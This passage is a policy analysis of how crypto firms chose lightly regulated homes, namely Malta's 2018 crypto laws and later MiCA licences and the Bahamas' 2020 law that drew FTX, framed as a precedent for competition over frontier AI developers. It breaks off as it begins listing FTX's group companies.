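# Crypto jurisdiction shopping as a precedent for AI regulatory havens

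## Crypto exchanges, licences and what makes a place a haven

Jurisdiction shopping is when a firm chooses its legal home mainly for the rules it will face there. Shipowners do it when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia, and American corporations do it when they incorporate in Delaware. Cryptocurrency firms did it on a large scale from about 2017, and between 2018 and 2022 Malta, the Bahamas, Singapore and Dubai wrote special rules to attract them. Several firms that moved there failed, most notably the exchange FTX in November 2022, and the four places tightened their rules in different ways.

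A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts firms from elsewhere by offering lighter, faster or more tailored rules than those where most of the firms' customers live. The term is neutral, since a haven can supervise its firms well.

In 2025 and 2026 governments began to make offers to frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training these models takes very large amounts of computing hardware and electricity, but a finished model can serve users in almost any country over the internet. If jurisdictions competed for AI developers as they did for crypto exchanges, which parts of the crypto record would repeat, which would not, and why?

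### What an exchange does with its customers' assets

A crypto exchange is a company that lets customers trade crypto assets such as bitcoin, and it usually holds those assets for them. A customer sends in dollars or coins, and the exchange credits the customer's account. When the customer trades, the exchange often changes only the entries in its own books. Nothing has to move on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records who controls each coin, until the customer withdraws.

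Anyone who has a coin's secret cryptographic key can spend the coin. Custody means holding assets, here the keys, on someone else's behalf. A customer who leaves coins on an exchange gives up the keys in return for a claim on the company, and that claim is worth only what the company can pay. In 2014 Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that had once been the largest bitcoin exchange in the world, filed for bankruptcy after the theft of about 850,000 bitcoin, then worth around $450 million (Xiong and Luo, 2024, *Global Trends in Cryptocurrency Regulation*). An exchange can also lose customers' coins by lending them out or trading with them, and the customers find out when they try to withdraw.

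The standard legal protection for an exchange's customers is segregation, the duty to keep their assets apart from the firm's own. If the exchange goes bankrupt, customers can reclaim their coins without waiting behind other creditors, provided the firm obeyed the duty and local insolvency law respects it. Segregation is easy to write into a statute but harder to check, because a supervisor has to compare the firm's internal books with the coins it controls, and do so repeatedly.

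Banks also use their customers' money, and lawfully, since a depositor lends to the bank and the bank lends to others. But a bank must hold capital against losses, can usually borrow from a central bank in a panic, and in most rich countries pays into a scheme that insures small deposits. A crypto exchange typically has none of these protections. A stock exchange poses a different risk, because it matches orders while brokers and custodians hold the shares. If the exchange went bankrupt, investors would still own their shares.

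The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found in *The Financial Stability Implications of Multifunction Crypto-asset Intermediaries* (2023) that large crypto exchanges combine a trading venue with custody, brokerage, lending and trading for their own account. In US securities markets, by contrast, the Board reports that exchanges, brokers, dealers and clearing agencies (which settle trades) generally register separately and meet separate requirements. EU law lets one investment firm set up both a trading venue and a brokerage, but requires separate legal entities and separate governance.

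Many exchanges also issue their own token and list it on their own market. The nearest equivalent in traditional finance is a stock exchange that lists its own shares, where the rules would typically require a prospectus and disclosure of large holdings. If an exchange holds a lot of its own token, the price of that asset depends heavily on confidence in the exchange, so it loses value just when the exchange needs it.

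The Financial Stability Board attributes the extra profits from combining functions partly to gaps in some countries' rules and partly to exchanges ignoring rules already in force elsewhere. It used only public information, and the firms disclosed so little that it could not estimate the size of most of their income streams. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, issued 18 recommendations on crypto in the same year. They cover six areas, including conflicts of interest from combined functions and the protection of client assets.

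### Home states and market states

Two kinds of state have power over an exchange. A home state is where the firm is incorporated, licensed or run. A market state is one whose residents the firm serves, wherever it is based.

Suppose an exchange has its company, licence and offices in state A, a small island, and nine-tenths of its customers in state B. State A can inspect the books, demand proof that customers' assets are kept separate from the exchange's own, withdraw the licence and ask a court to appoint a liquidator. State B can do almost none of this directly, but it can forbid the exchange to solicit its residents, order internet providers to block the site, press the banks that handle the customers' dollars, and prosecute executives who come within its reach. The authorities of Alberta, Ontario and Quebec, for example, keep public blacklists that target offshore trading platforms.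 Most of these strong powers work by cutting the exchange off, and state B learns little from using them about whether the exchange holds the coins it owes its customers.

The two states differ in their incentives as well as their powers. State A gets the licence fees, the salaries and the office rents, but if the coins disappear, nine-tenths of the customers who lose them live in state B. State A therefore has less reason to pay for good supervision than state B would have in its place.

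States can narrow the gap by sharing information, but so far they share little about crypto. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025) warns that firms may do most of their business outside the state where they are domiciled, and that regulators there may lack the tools to give or receive the information needed to monitor them. The main channel is an IOSCO agreement signed by 130 authorities. Securities regulators use it mostly for enforcement cases, which tend to come after the harm. A central bank or banking regulator that supervises crypto may not be a party to it.

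Inside the European Union, the balance between home and market states is different because of the passport, the right to serve all member states on a licence from one of them. If A and B are both members and the passport covers the business, B must admit A's exchange and rely largely on A's supervision. Crypto firms gained this right through the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). MiCA took full effect at the end of 2024 and replaced national crypto laws with rules that apply directly in every member state, though national authorities still enforce them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Digital Assets Regulation* (2024). A member state can no longer attract firms with looser rules, but it can still offer a quicker or less inquisitive regulator, and its licence is worth more to firms than before because it now gives access to 27 countries.

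The grey list puts a different kind of pressure on home states. It is the public list of countries under increased monitoring by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body on money laundering. A listed country has agreed with the FATF to fix named weaknesses by set dates. The FATF does not tell banks to treat such a country's customers as high-risk, but many banks check payments to and from it more closely anyway, which adds expense and delays across the whole economy. A government that courts crypto firms may collect their fees for years and then find that lax controls are raising costs for exporters and ordinary banks. In October 2018 the FATF extended its standards to crypto firms, so its assessments came to include the supervision of exchanges.

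### What a haven can offer

Of the things they offer exchanges, governments mention legal certainty most. In 2018 it was unclear in many countries whether a given token was a security, a commodity or something existing law didn't cover. A licence settled the question, at least in the place that issued it. It may also have helped exchanges deal with banks, which they need to move customers' ordinary money in and out.

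Jurisdictions also compete on speed and tax. Gibraltar introduced a law for blockchain firms in January 2018, which the World Economic Forum describes as the first of its kind, and stressed quick market entry along with its reputation. It also did not tax income or capital gains from digital asset transactions outside the territory. Bermuda passed a licensing law the same year and charged no tax on digital assets, income or capital gains. Hammer notes in *Structural Themes in Global Digital Asset Regulation* that firms there could also ask the finance minister for an undertaking that would shield them from future taxes. Such an undertaking is worth more to a firm than a low tax rate that the next parliament can raise.

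Low fees and small capital requirements matter too, particularly to start-ups. And some firms want weak supervision, which no government advertises.

Most havens made their offer through a bespoke regime, meaning a law or regulator created for one industry instead of applying existing financial law to it. Bespoke regimes are also common outside havens. In a 2023 Bank for International Settlements survey of 86 jurisdictions, cited by the World Economic Forum, 48% had or were preparing bespoke crypto rules and only 9% relied on existing financial regulation.

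Whether a country writes a special law for crypto is often a poor guide to how strict its rules are. Bermuda's crypto-specific law carries up to five years in prison for operating without a licence and penalties of up to $10 million for non-compliance. Switzerland mostly applies its ordinary financial statutes to crypto, but its fintech licence, which allows deposits of up to 100 million francs, exempts the holder from the capital adequacy and liquidity rules that bind banks. Neither country's written rules show how often regulators inspect firms.

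Differences in enforcement are the hardest to see from outside. By August 2025 the Bahamas was one of 11 jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board's review with a finished framework for crypto firms. It was also one of seven whose reporting requirements the reviewers found limited, and it checked the accuracy of firms' reports mainly through meetings and inspections. Among larger states, France and the Netherlands had authorised 18 crypto firms between them without comprehensive reporting on the firms' finances and risks. The review measured how far each jurisdiction had got in writing and adopting rules, not how well the rules worked, so a finished framework is weak evidence that customers there are safe.

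### Three theories of regulatory competition

Scholars were arguing about jurisdiction shopping long before bitcoin, mostly over Delaware. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware, a very small state, has attracted most of the large public companies. Incorporations brought in an average of 17% of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000.

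In 1974 William Cary called the competition between states for incorporations a race for the bottom. He argued that because managers choose where to incorporate, states that want the fees write laws that please managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital market. Winter argued that a company under bad law will be worth less to investors, pay more for capital and become a takeover target, so managers who want to keep their jobs will choose law that protects shareholders. He therefore saw competition between rule-makers as useful. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, broadly sides with Winter and reads the evidence as showing that competition has raised shareholder wealth. She adds that companies know a state that depends on incorporation fees has a strong reason to keep its law up to date.

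Romano argues that competition works in corporate law because its costs and benefits fall on the managers and shareholders who are party to the arrangement, with no significant spillover onto others. Where a state can push costs onto non-residents, she expects it to supply too much of the policy in question. An exchange in state A with customers in state B looks much more like this second case.

Customers choose their exchange just as shareholders choose their shares, but they can see less of what they are choosing. This weakens one possible defence of competition, that customers will leave a badly supervised exchange. Winter's mechanism works only if investors can observe the quality of the law and pay less for companies under poor law. Most exchanges are private companies that publish little about their ownership or accounts, and customers cannot easily tell whether the firm has kept their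 coins segregated or lent them out. They can see fees, speed and the range of tokens on offer, so firms have more reason to compete on those.

The third theory, bonding, comes from research on foreign companies that list their shares in New York. The legal scholar Jack Coffee argued that these companies choose to submit to stricter American rules because investors will pay more for shares in a firm that has bound itself in this way. Foreign companies' cost of capital tends to fall when they list in the United States, which gives the theory some support. Critics answer that American regulators seldom pursue foreign companies and that private lawsuits against them are rare, so listing may constrain them very little.

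Bonding predicts that some crypto exchanges will pay for a demanding licence because customers, banks and institutional investors trust the regulator behind it. It also implies that a firm can cheat by getting a strict-looking licence that nobody enforces, which earns much of the same trust as long as outsiders cannot tell the difference. The theories can all be true at once, each of different firms. Which one fits a given case depends on who bore the losses when a firm failed, and whether the haven's stricter licences attracted firms or drove them away.

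### Why crypto firms were moving in 2017 and 2018

Token sales, also called initial coin offerings, drove the crypto boom of 2017. A project would create a token and sell it to the public online to raise money, often before it had a product. Exchanges then listed the tokens and earned trading fees. Both sellers and exchanges needed a country that would let them operate, and this was getting harder in two of the largest markets.

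In September 2017 China's central bank and six other agencies declared token sales illegal and barred trading platforms from exchanging tokens for ordinary money. The big mainland exchanges stopped domestic trading within weeks, and their founders looked for places to operate abroad.

The United States imposed no outright ban. In July 2017 its Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that tokens sold by The DAO were securities. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on computer code and had lost about 3.6 million units of the cryptocurrency ether to an attacker the year before. Anyone selling similar tokens to Americans, even from abroad, would have to register with the Commission or qualify for an exemption. Another US agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had already acted against a foreign exchange. In June 2016 it ordered Bitfinex, based in Hong Kong, to pay $75,000 for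 offering illegal leveraged trades to American retail customers and failing to register. Xiong and Luo present the fine as a response to the theft of about 120,000 bitcoin from Bitfinex, but the theft happened two months after the order, so the agency was acting as a market state without a disaster to prompt it.

Some governments remained open to crypto businesses. Japan, where Mt. Gox had failed, began requiring exchanges to register in 2017 and set security and audit requirements. Xiong and Luo name Switzerland and Singapore as popular destinations for token sales that left stricter countries, though they don't count the moves. They also cite research that found the cost of switching between legal territories comparatively low. That is plausible for an exchange of the time, which consisted largely of software, rented servers and staff who could work from almost anywhere. Its customers used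 a website and might not notice that the company had moved to another country.

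## Malta: the 2018 crypto laws and the later EU licences

Malta is an EU member state of a little over half a million people. By 2017 it already earned part of its income by licensing businesses, mainly online gambling companies, whose customers were abroad. That year Joseph Muscat's government decided to license crypto businesses too. Its campaign used the slogan "Blockchain Island", a name the consultant Steve Tendon had coined in 2016 while drafting a national strategy, according to BusinessNow.mt.

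Christopher Buttigieg, head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt in 2025 that crypto companies were already arriving in 2017, and that the authority's board advised the government to regulate and supervise them. The resulting law borrowed heavily from EU securities legislation. So while Malta advertised itself as an easy place to do business, its regulator was preparing a fairly demanding licence.

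### Three acts and a test for tokens

Parliament passed three acts in mid-2018. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act created a second regulator, the MDIA, to deal with the technology itself. The Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act let the MDIA certify blockchain systems and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. It also created two regulated roles. Systems auditors review the software, and technical administrators must be able to step in if the software causes users serious losses or breaks the law. Nobody needed a certificate to operate, although Chambers' *The Malta Digital Innovation Authority bringing sanity to the Blockchain Island frenzy* notes that another regulator could demand one. The MDIA reasoned, according to MaltaCEOs.mt's *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*, that each sector's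 regulator could best judge the risks in that sector.

The *Virtual Financial Assets Act* (2018) was compulsory and mattered far more to exchanges. From 1 November 2018, anyone who ran an exchange, held crypto for customers, traded for them or managed their crypto portfolios "in or from within Malta" needed an MFSA licence.

The act sorts blockchain tokens into four classes. Electronic money and financial instruments, such as a share in token form, stay under existing financial law. A virtual token, which holders can use only to get goods or services on the platform that issued it or within a small network of platforms, needs no licence. Everything else, including bitcoin, is a virtual financial asset (VFA). The act required the MFSA to introduce a test for classifying tokens, and firms had to apply it before issuing a token or offering a service in it. The test is a questionnaire that checks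 a token against the other three classes in turn and classifies it as a VFA if it fits none of them.

Issuers had a reason to present their tokens as vouchers, which were exempt. The act makes this difficult, because a token that holders can convert into another class counts as that class, and an exchange does not count as a platform. A voucher that people could trade on an exchange would therefore lose its exemption. The firm had to prove its classification, and the MFSA could overrule it. These rules addressed the legal uncertainty of 2018, but they settled a token's status only in Malta.

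Anyone selling a new virtual financial asset to the public had to register a whitepaper describing the project. The act lists 38 items of information about the offer that the whitepaper should contain where they apply, from the exchange rate to the name of whoever audited the smart contract. Issuers were liable to buyers who lost money because of an untrue statement, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. By the end of 2022 the Malta Financial Services Authority had registered two whitepapers.

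Firms could apply for a licence only through a VFA agent, a private lawyer, accountant, auditor or corporate services firm registered with the MFSA. The agent had to assess whether the client was fit to hold a licence, give the MFSA full information and report the client's breaches. This let a small regulator pass much of the early checking to others, but the agents were hired by the clients they checked. The act required agents to stay independent and barred them from being the client's employees, yet it expressly allowed their partners and colleagues to sell the same client legal, financial or accounting services. An agent who committed an offence faced a fine of up to €500,000 and up to six months in prison. A licence holder faced a fine of up to €10 million, or three times the profit if that was more, and up to six years in prison.

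The EU had no passport for crypto before MiCA, so the act could not offer access to the rest of the bloc. A Maltese licence holder that served customers in Germany or France also had to comply with German or French law.

### From 180 firms to 15 licences

Binance said in March 2018 that it would move to Malta. OKEx (later renamed OKX) and the Polish exchange BitBay announced moves to Malta around the same time, and the American exchange Bittrex set up an international platform there. The South Korean exchange Coinone opened a Maltese business that closed within a year.

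Under the transitional terms, a firm already working in Malta when the act took effect could notify the MFSA and carry on for a year without a licence, complying with the new rules on a best-effort basis. If it applied for a licence in time, it could continue until the MFSA decided. The MFSA granted its first licences only in 2021, so for more than two years the exchanges in Malta operated under something close to the light regime that the slogan suggested.

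Most of the following counts come from the MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision* (2023). The number of exchanges comes from the MFSA's *34 prospective Virtual Financial Asset (VFA) Service Providers submit letter of intent* (2019), and the January 2020 figures come from Lovin Malta (2020).

| Date | Position of the firms |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | 180 had notified the MFSA that they would use the transitional period |
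| October 2019 | 89 had declared that they were closing, 34 (21 of them exchanges) had sent a letter of intent to apply, 57 had done neither |
| January 2020 | 8 formal applications, no licences |
| August 2021 | 11 licences, 4 approvals in principle, 1 application in progress, 12 withdrawals |
| June 2023 | 32 applications since the start: 15 authorised, 14 withdrawn or refused, 3 pending |

Of the 15 firms authorised by June 2023, three had handed back their licences and one had not started business. According to the MFSA, its licensees made up less than 0.5% of the world's registered crypto firms.

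MaltaToday's *Malta’s cryptocurrency flop*, published in spring 2020, said that about 70% of firms had given up. That figure seems to compare the 57 silent firms with the 26 still applying, and to leave out the 89 that had formally closed. Including those raises the share to about 85%. The 57 included Palladium Exchange, which had appeared beside Muscat at the Malta Stock Exchange to launch a €150 million token offering. Half of the proceeds were to buy control of a European bank. Binance never applied for a licence.

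People in the industry blamed cost and strictness for how few firms stayed. Leon Siegmund, a board member of Malta's Blockchain Association, complained of "technocracy, rent-seeking and EU-obedience" in Malta Business Weekly's *70% of “Blockchain Island” firms have given up*. Applicants had to pay an agent as well as the MFSA, and wait a long time. Maltese banks also largely refused to open accounts for crypto firms, because they feared trouble with the foreign banks that handled their international payments. An exchange that cannot receive euros has little use for a licence, and although a government can write a crypto law fairly quickly, it cannot order banks to take crypto firms as customers.

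The MFSA regards the same numbers as a success. It says its standards filtered out all but the serious firms, and that it forced some applicants to withdraw over weak governance or weak anti-money-laundering controls. This is partly right, but at least 146 of the 180 firms left before applying, so the MFSA never examined them. Some of these firms probably knew they would fail, while others may have been sound businesses that could not justify the expense. The published figures do not separate the two groups.

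The law also came at a bad time. Bitcoin lost roughly four-fifths of its value between December 2017 and December 2018, and the market for new tokens shrank with it, so many of the law's intended users were running out of money when it took effect. Politics probably mattered less than people often suppose. Muscat announced his resignation in December 2019, during a crisis over the investigation into the 2017 murder of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, and Robert Abela succeeded him in January 2020. The new government was less keen on the slogan, but the 146 firms had already left or fallen silent by then.

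The MFSA gave licensed firms considerable attention. It reports nine full inspections in 2021, mostly within months of licensing, and says it visited every active licence holder at least once in 2022. Its total staff grew from 230 in 2018 to 550 in 2025. The case doesn't fit a race to the bottom well. Malta's supervision was weakest during the transitional period, and once firms could no longer avoid the stricter licence, most left rather than seek the reputation it might have given them. Bonding, the idea that firms seek out strict rules to win trust, describes only the dozen or so that remained.

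### The grey list

On 25 June 2021 the FATF put Malta on its grey list, a rare step against an EU member state. Malta agreed to a narrow action plan. The authorities had to show that the register of companies' real owners was accurate and that they punished companies and advisers who gave false information. They also had to make better use of financial intelligence against tax evasion and the laundering of its proceeds. The FATF checked that Malta had completed the plan and removed it from the list on 17 June 2022, less than a year later, which is quick by the FATF's standards.

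None of these items concerned crypto, and the process that led to the listing began before Malta had licensed any exchange. Inspectors from Moneyval, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, visited in November 2018, the month the Virtual Financial Assets Act took effect, and their critical report followed in 2019. By the time of the visit, Malta had older and larger problems than crypto. In November 2018 the European Central Bank also withdrew the licence of Pilatus Bank, a small Maltese bank whose chairman US authorities had arrested that March.

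Crypto may still have made matters somewhat worse. Between 2018 and 2020 Malta hosted scores of unlicensed exchanges, a business the FATF had just brought under its standards, while its authorities were trying to persuade foreign assessors that they had financial crime under control. Buttigieg later said, as acting head of the MFSA, that the Blockchain Island strategy had needed more investment to address the risks, according to Lovin Malta's *I Don’t Like The Term ‘Blockchain Island’, Says Acting MFSA Head*. That admission concerned crypto policy and did not link crypto to the FATF's decision. On the evidence, crypto was at most a minor cause of the listing.

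The economic cost of Malta's year on the grey list is hard to estimate. Firms complained of slower payments and longer checks by foreign banks, but some of the damage came before the listing in June 2021. Bank of Valletta, the country's largest bank, had by then already lost important foreign partners for its dollar payments. National output figures do not help much either, because Malta's economy was recovering strongly from the pandemic throughout the period and tourists were coming back, which could easily hide a moderate loss from the listing.

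### Fast licences under MiCA

From the end of 2024 the MiCA passport made a Maltese licence much more valuable, though the rules for licence holders changed little. Malta's act and MiCA both draw on the EU's main directive on securities markets, and Chambers' *Maltese Parliament approves updates to the VFA Act ahead of MiCA* finds very few differences between the two. MiCA also let member states use a simplified procedure for firms they had already licensed under national law, and Malta was quick to use it.

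By 10 July 2025 the MFSA's register listed four MiCA licence holders, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025). Three were large international firms (OKX, Crypto.com and Bitpanda), and the fourth was the smaller ZBX. CryptoSlate's *European watchdog warns of ‘inadequate’ Malta crypto licensing for MiCA regulations* counts 53 licences across the EU at about that time and ranks Malta just behind Germany and the Netherlands, although it counts five Maltese licences rather than four.

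In Malta, market access seems to have mattered more to crypto firms than the content of the rules. Most firms in 2019 did not pursue a demanding Maltese licence that was valid only in Malta, but large exchanges wanted a similar licence from the same regulator in 2025, when it gave them access to the EU market. The two years aren't fully comparable, because crypto prices were much higher in 2025 and MiCA required exchanges with EU customers to get a licence somewhere.

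OKX's case drew the most attention. The MFSA granted its licence in January 2025, and on 24 February an OKX company pleaded guilty in New York to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $500 million. US prosecutors said OKX had served American customers for years while officially barring them. The plea concerned conduct in the United States, and the licensed Maltese company, Okcoin Europe, was not the defendant. But a settlement of that size takes months to negotiate, so a regulator vetting the group in late 2024 had good reason to ask about it.

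Then in April Malta's anti-money-laundering agency, the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit, fined Okcoin Europe $1.2 million for breaches that dated back to 2023. Malta had given the company access to 27 countries before it finished dealing with those breaches.

### The peer review of July 2025

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates national securities regulators but did not license crypto firms. It had tried to keep those regulators from competing on leniency. In December 2024 its board, on which the national regulators sit, agreed to discuss licence applications jointly, and in January 2025 ESMA published guidance meant to stop firms from exploiting differences between countries. In April 2025 the board ordered a review of how Malta's regulator, the MFSA, had authorised one crypto firm.

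ESMA published its findings on 10 July without naming the firm, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report*. The firm may be OKX, but this is an inference: CoinDesk's report, *Europe’s Financial Watchdog Probes Malta Over Fast-Track MiCA Authorizations*, discussed OKX alongside the review, and the dates would fit.

The reviewers found that the MFSA fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on authorisation. They found that it had granted the licence while material issues were still open with the firm's business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering. CryptoRank's *EU regulator flags Malta's MiCA license* reports that the reviewers accepted that no licensing decision is free of risk, but thought the MFSA should have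 taken more time because these problems were too serious to leave for later supervision.

A regulator has the most leverage just before it grants a licence, because the firm has strong reasons to fix whatever is holding up approval. Afterwards the firm has customers, who would be hurt if the regulator suspended its licence.

Malta's defence is better than much of the coverage suggested. In its response, the MFSA (2025) stressed that the review had found it largely met expectations overall, and that it had supervised crypto firms for years before most other EU regulators had a comparable regime. An experienced regulator that already holds a firm's file can properly decide faster than one starting from nothing. The reviewers also gave the MFSA the top rating for resources, which counters the common suspicion that a small state cannot afford competent staff. They judged its actions after granting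 the licence largely appropriate and proportionate. They examined one authorisation in one country, so their report cannot show that Malta was laxer than Germany or the Netherlands, which nobody had reviewed in the same way.

Some of the MFSA's other evidence is weaker. It cited more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties in 2024, but these totals appear to cover every kind of financial firm it supervises. The average penalty per enforcement action was under €7,000. Buttigieg said the authority would carry out all of ESMA's recommendations by the end of September 2025 and had asked its internal auditors to confirm this.

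### Who should supervise crypto firms in the EU

The review strengthened an existing worry among other regulators. On 15 September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian securities regulators jointly called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly, saying that the first months of MiCA had shown major differences in how national authorities applied it. The French regulator also raised the possibility of refusing to recognise a licence from another member state, though it acknowledged that this would be legally difficult and bad for the single market. In effect, market states were threatening to take back powers they had given up under the passport.

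The MFSA opposed the change, arguing that centralised supervision would at that stage add a layer of bureaucracy and make the EU less competitive. Buttigieg instead proposed closer cooperation between national regulators, who could often settle concerns by talking to each other. Malta has an interest in keeping the work, because the licence fees and some of the jobs depend on it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. MiCA had applied to exchanges for less than nine months, and a supervisor in Paris, where ESMA has its offices, would need time to learn what the MFSA already knew about its firms. The argument is weaker on incentives, because cooperation gives other countries information about a Maltese firm but leaves the licensing decision to a state where few of the firm's customers live.

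In December 2025, as part of a larger package on capital markets, the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of all crypto service providers to ESMA, which was more than the three regulators had asked for. The plan needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states in the Council. Malta objected again, and Luxembourg and Ireland, which have large financial industries, have also resisted more central supervision.

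When MiCA's transitional period ended on 1 July 2026, national regulators were still in charge of licensing. A week earlier, after ESMA had called on firms without authorisation to wind down in an orderly way, the MFSA addressed the boards of Maltese firms about moving from the 2018 licences to MiCA in *VFA Licence and Transition to CASP under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Act* (2026). If the Commission's proposal becomes law, Malta will no longer be able to offer crypto firms its own regulator, though it will still be able to offer its tax system and lawyers.

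### Certifying AI systems

The MDIA, the technology regulator created in 2018, turned to AI within a year of the first crypto laws. In 2019 it launched a national strategy that called Malta "The Ultimate AI Launchpad", according to Legal 500's *Country Comparative Guides 2026 Artificial Intelligence Malta* (2026). That October, its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) announced what the MDIA called the world's first national certification programme for AI. The programme extended the blockchain scheme to AI systems, so a developer could have an approved auditor examine a system and then ask the MDIA for a certificate. It aimed to promote ethical, transparent and socially responsible AI. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence in Malta* compares the approach, which considered the risks of each use, to the later EU AI Act.

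It is unclear whether any AI developer obtained a certificate. The chairperson's address in the MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 describes certification as the authority's original focus and says its role has since broadened, but it names no certified AI system. The MDIA would probably have mentioned any well-known customers of a world-first scheme, so take-up was most likely very small.

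Low demand would not be surprising, because the scheme was voluntary and the certificate gave firms access to no new markets. Its value depended on customers abroad recognising and trusting a new agency in a small country. In *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, the MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told Camilleri Clarke that certification might become mandatory as EU policy developed. EU law did develop, but the AI Act brought its own requirements and assessment procedures.

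The MDIA has since become Malta's lead authority for the AI Act. It had 44 employees in 2025, over a third more than the year before, and Brincat says that Malta was the first member state to publish national legislation fully implementing the act. The MDIA's new powers do not cover the most capable general-purpose models, because the act reserves their supervision to the European Commission.

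## The Bahamas: the 2020 digital assets law and FTX's move

The Bahamas, a country of about 400,000 people, earns roughly half its national income from tourism. In September 2019, Hurricane Dorian wrecked much of Abaco and Grand Bahama. The Inter-American Development Bank estimated the damage and losses at $3.4 billion, about a quarter of annual GDP. Six months later the country closed its borders because of the pandemic, and visitor numbers fell from about 7.2 million in 2019 to 1.8 million in 2020.

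Offshore banking, the country's other large export, had been declining for much longer. The FATF declared the Bahamas uncooperative in 2000, and foreign governments then pressed for information about their taxpayers' accounts. The number of licensed banks and trust companies roughly halved over the next twenty years. In 2018 the country went onto the FATF's grey list. It came off in December 2020, according to the Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Summary of Key Findings Proliferation of Financing National Risk Assessment 2025* (2026). Its new crypto law took effect the same month.

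Work on that law began before Dorian and the pandemic, so neither can explain why the project started. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, which regulates securities firms, investment funds and company service providers, began studying digital tokens in March 2018. It compared the rules of 13 jurisdictions and was working on a first draft by the end of the year, according to its 2023 paper *The Bahamas’ Approach to the Regulation of Digital Asset Businesses*. The disasters may explain why the process was rushed at the end, when the Commission held a one-week public consultation in October 2020, compared with eight weeks for the first consultation in spring 2019.

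The Commission wanted to help turn the country into an international fintech hub, and believed that falling behind would threaten Bahamian finance. PAM Insight's *Bahamas introduces digital assets bill* reported that the finance minister, Peter Turnquest, presented the bill as a way to expand the regulated financial sector. The bill also gave the Commission, which was to police the new industry, a legal duty to promote conditions for "innovation and development of digital asset businesses within The Bahamas".

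### What the 2020 law required

The Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges (DARE) Act came into force on 14 December 2020. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Consultation Paper* (2020) contains the final bill, published six weeks before the act appeared in the official gazette.

Under the bill, only a legal entity registered with the Commission could run a crypto business "in or from within The Bahamas". An applicant had to send a business plan with financial projections, a list of fees, and forms on every founder, owner and director. An exchange also had to submit its trading and listing rules for approval and show that it had controls against fraud and market abuse. The Commission could approve an exchange if it was "fit and proper" and had enough capacity and resources.

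The bill sets no minimum capital requirement. It requires only that registrants "meet all financial requirements as may be prescribed," which leaves the amount to later regulations.

Two clauses deal with customers' assets. Every registered business had to "have effective arrangements in place for the protection of client assets and money", and an exchange needed adequate systems for "the safeguarding and administration of assets belonging to investors". The part of the bill on crypto businesses does not expressly require a firm to segregate customers' assets from its own or forbid it to lend customers' coins. The Commission could reasonably have argued that an exchange that lent coins without permission had no effective arrangements for protecting them. But an inspector can check compliance with a specific duty such as segregation much more easily than with a general duty to have effective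 arrangements.

Chambers notes that custody and wallet services also needed registration under a separate law, the Financial and Corporate Service Providers Act of 2020. An exchange that held customers' coins provided custody as well as trading, so two laws covered it.

The audit provisions were also thin. A business needed the Commission's written approval to appoint an auditor and had to submit to on-site or remote examinations. The same part of the bill did not itself require an annual audit or any regular proof that the firm held what it owed.

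The legislation also showed signs of haste. The published bill still contained a drafter's comment mark in the middle of a clause. The gazette then left out two of the act's schedules by mistake and printed them five months later, according to the Official Gazette of The Bahamas' *Corrigendum* (2021). One was the form firms had to use to report changes such as a new compliance officer. These errors are not known to have harmed anyone, and the schedules were in print by the time FTX arrived.

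### FTX moves from Hong Kong

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019, and by 2021 he was running both from Hong Kong. That year the Hong Kong government proposed to license exchanges and let them serve only professional investors, so FTX would have lost its retail customers there. The city also made many travellers quarantine for up to three weeks.

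FTX incorporated a Bahamian company, FTX Digital Markets, on 22 July 2021, according to the *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, 2022). It announced the company's registration on 20 September and confirmed four days later that it had moved its own headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas (CoinDesk, *FTX Moves Headquarters From Hong Kong to Bahamas*, 2021). At the same time, China's central bank declared all crypto business illegal.

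At most 60 days passed between the company's incorporation and its registration, while the first licences in Malta took more than two years. A firm that wanted to move quickly would have noticed the difference, even though the Commission may have started its checks before the company formally existed and the Bahamian registration was simpler than a Maltese licence.

Bankman-Fried told Blockworks that a main reason for the move was "the proactive stance taken by The Bahamas and its regulatory bodies on cryptocurrencies". Another was the lack of quarantine. This is a fairly clear case of jurisdiction shopping, though his account does not show whether the rules alone would have brought FTX to Nassau. Blockworks' *FTX to Establish ‘Substantial Presence’ in the Bahamas* reported that 50 employees had asked to transfer and that FTX planned to hire Bahamians in finance, marketing and software.

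Philip Davis became prime minister three days before the registration was made public. He called FTX's arrival "proof that we are headed in the right direction", according to CoinGeek's *Bahamas shores up digital asset loopholes with DARE Act*, and cut the ribbon at its office. In April 2022 he joined the groundbreaking for a headquarters that FTX said would cost $60 million. That month FTX co-hosted a conference in Nassau where Bill Clinton and Tony Blair spoke. The group also gave to local charities and bought around $250 million of Bahamian property, equal to about 2% of the country's annual output. This spending gave the Bahamas another reason to be lenient with a firm whose customers nearly all lived elsewhere.

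### What the registration covered

FTX was a group of more than 100 companies, and the Bahamian registration covered one of them. The main companies were these:

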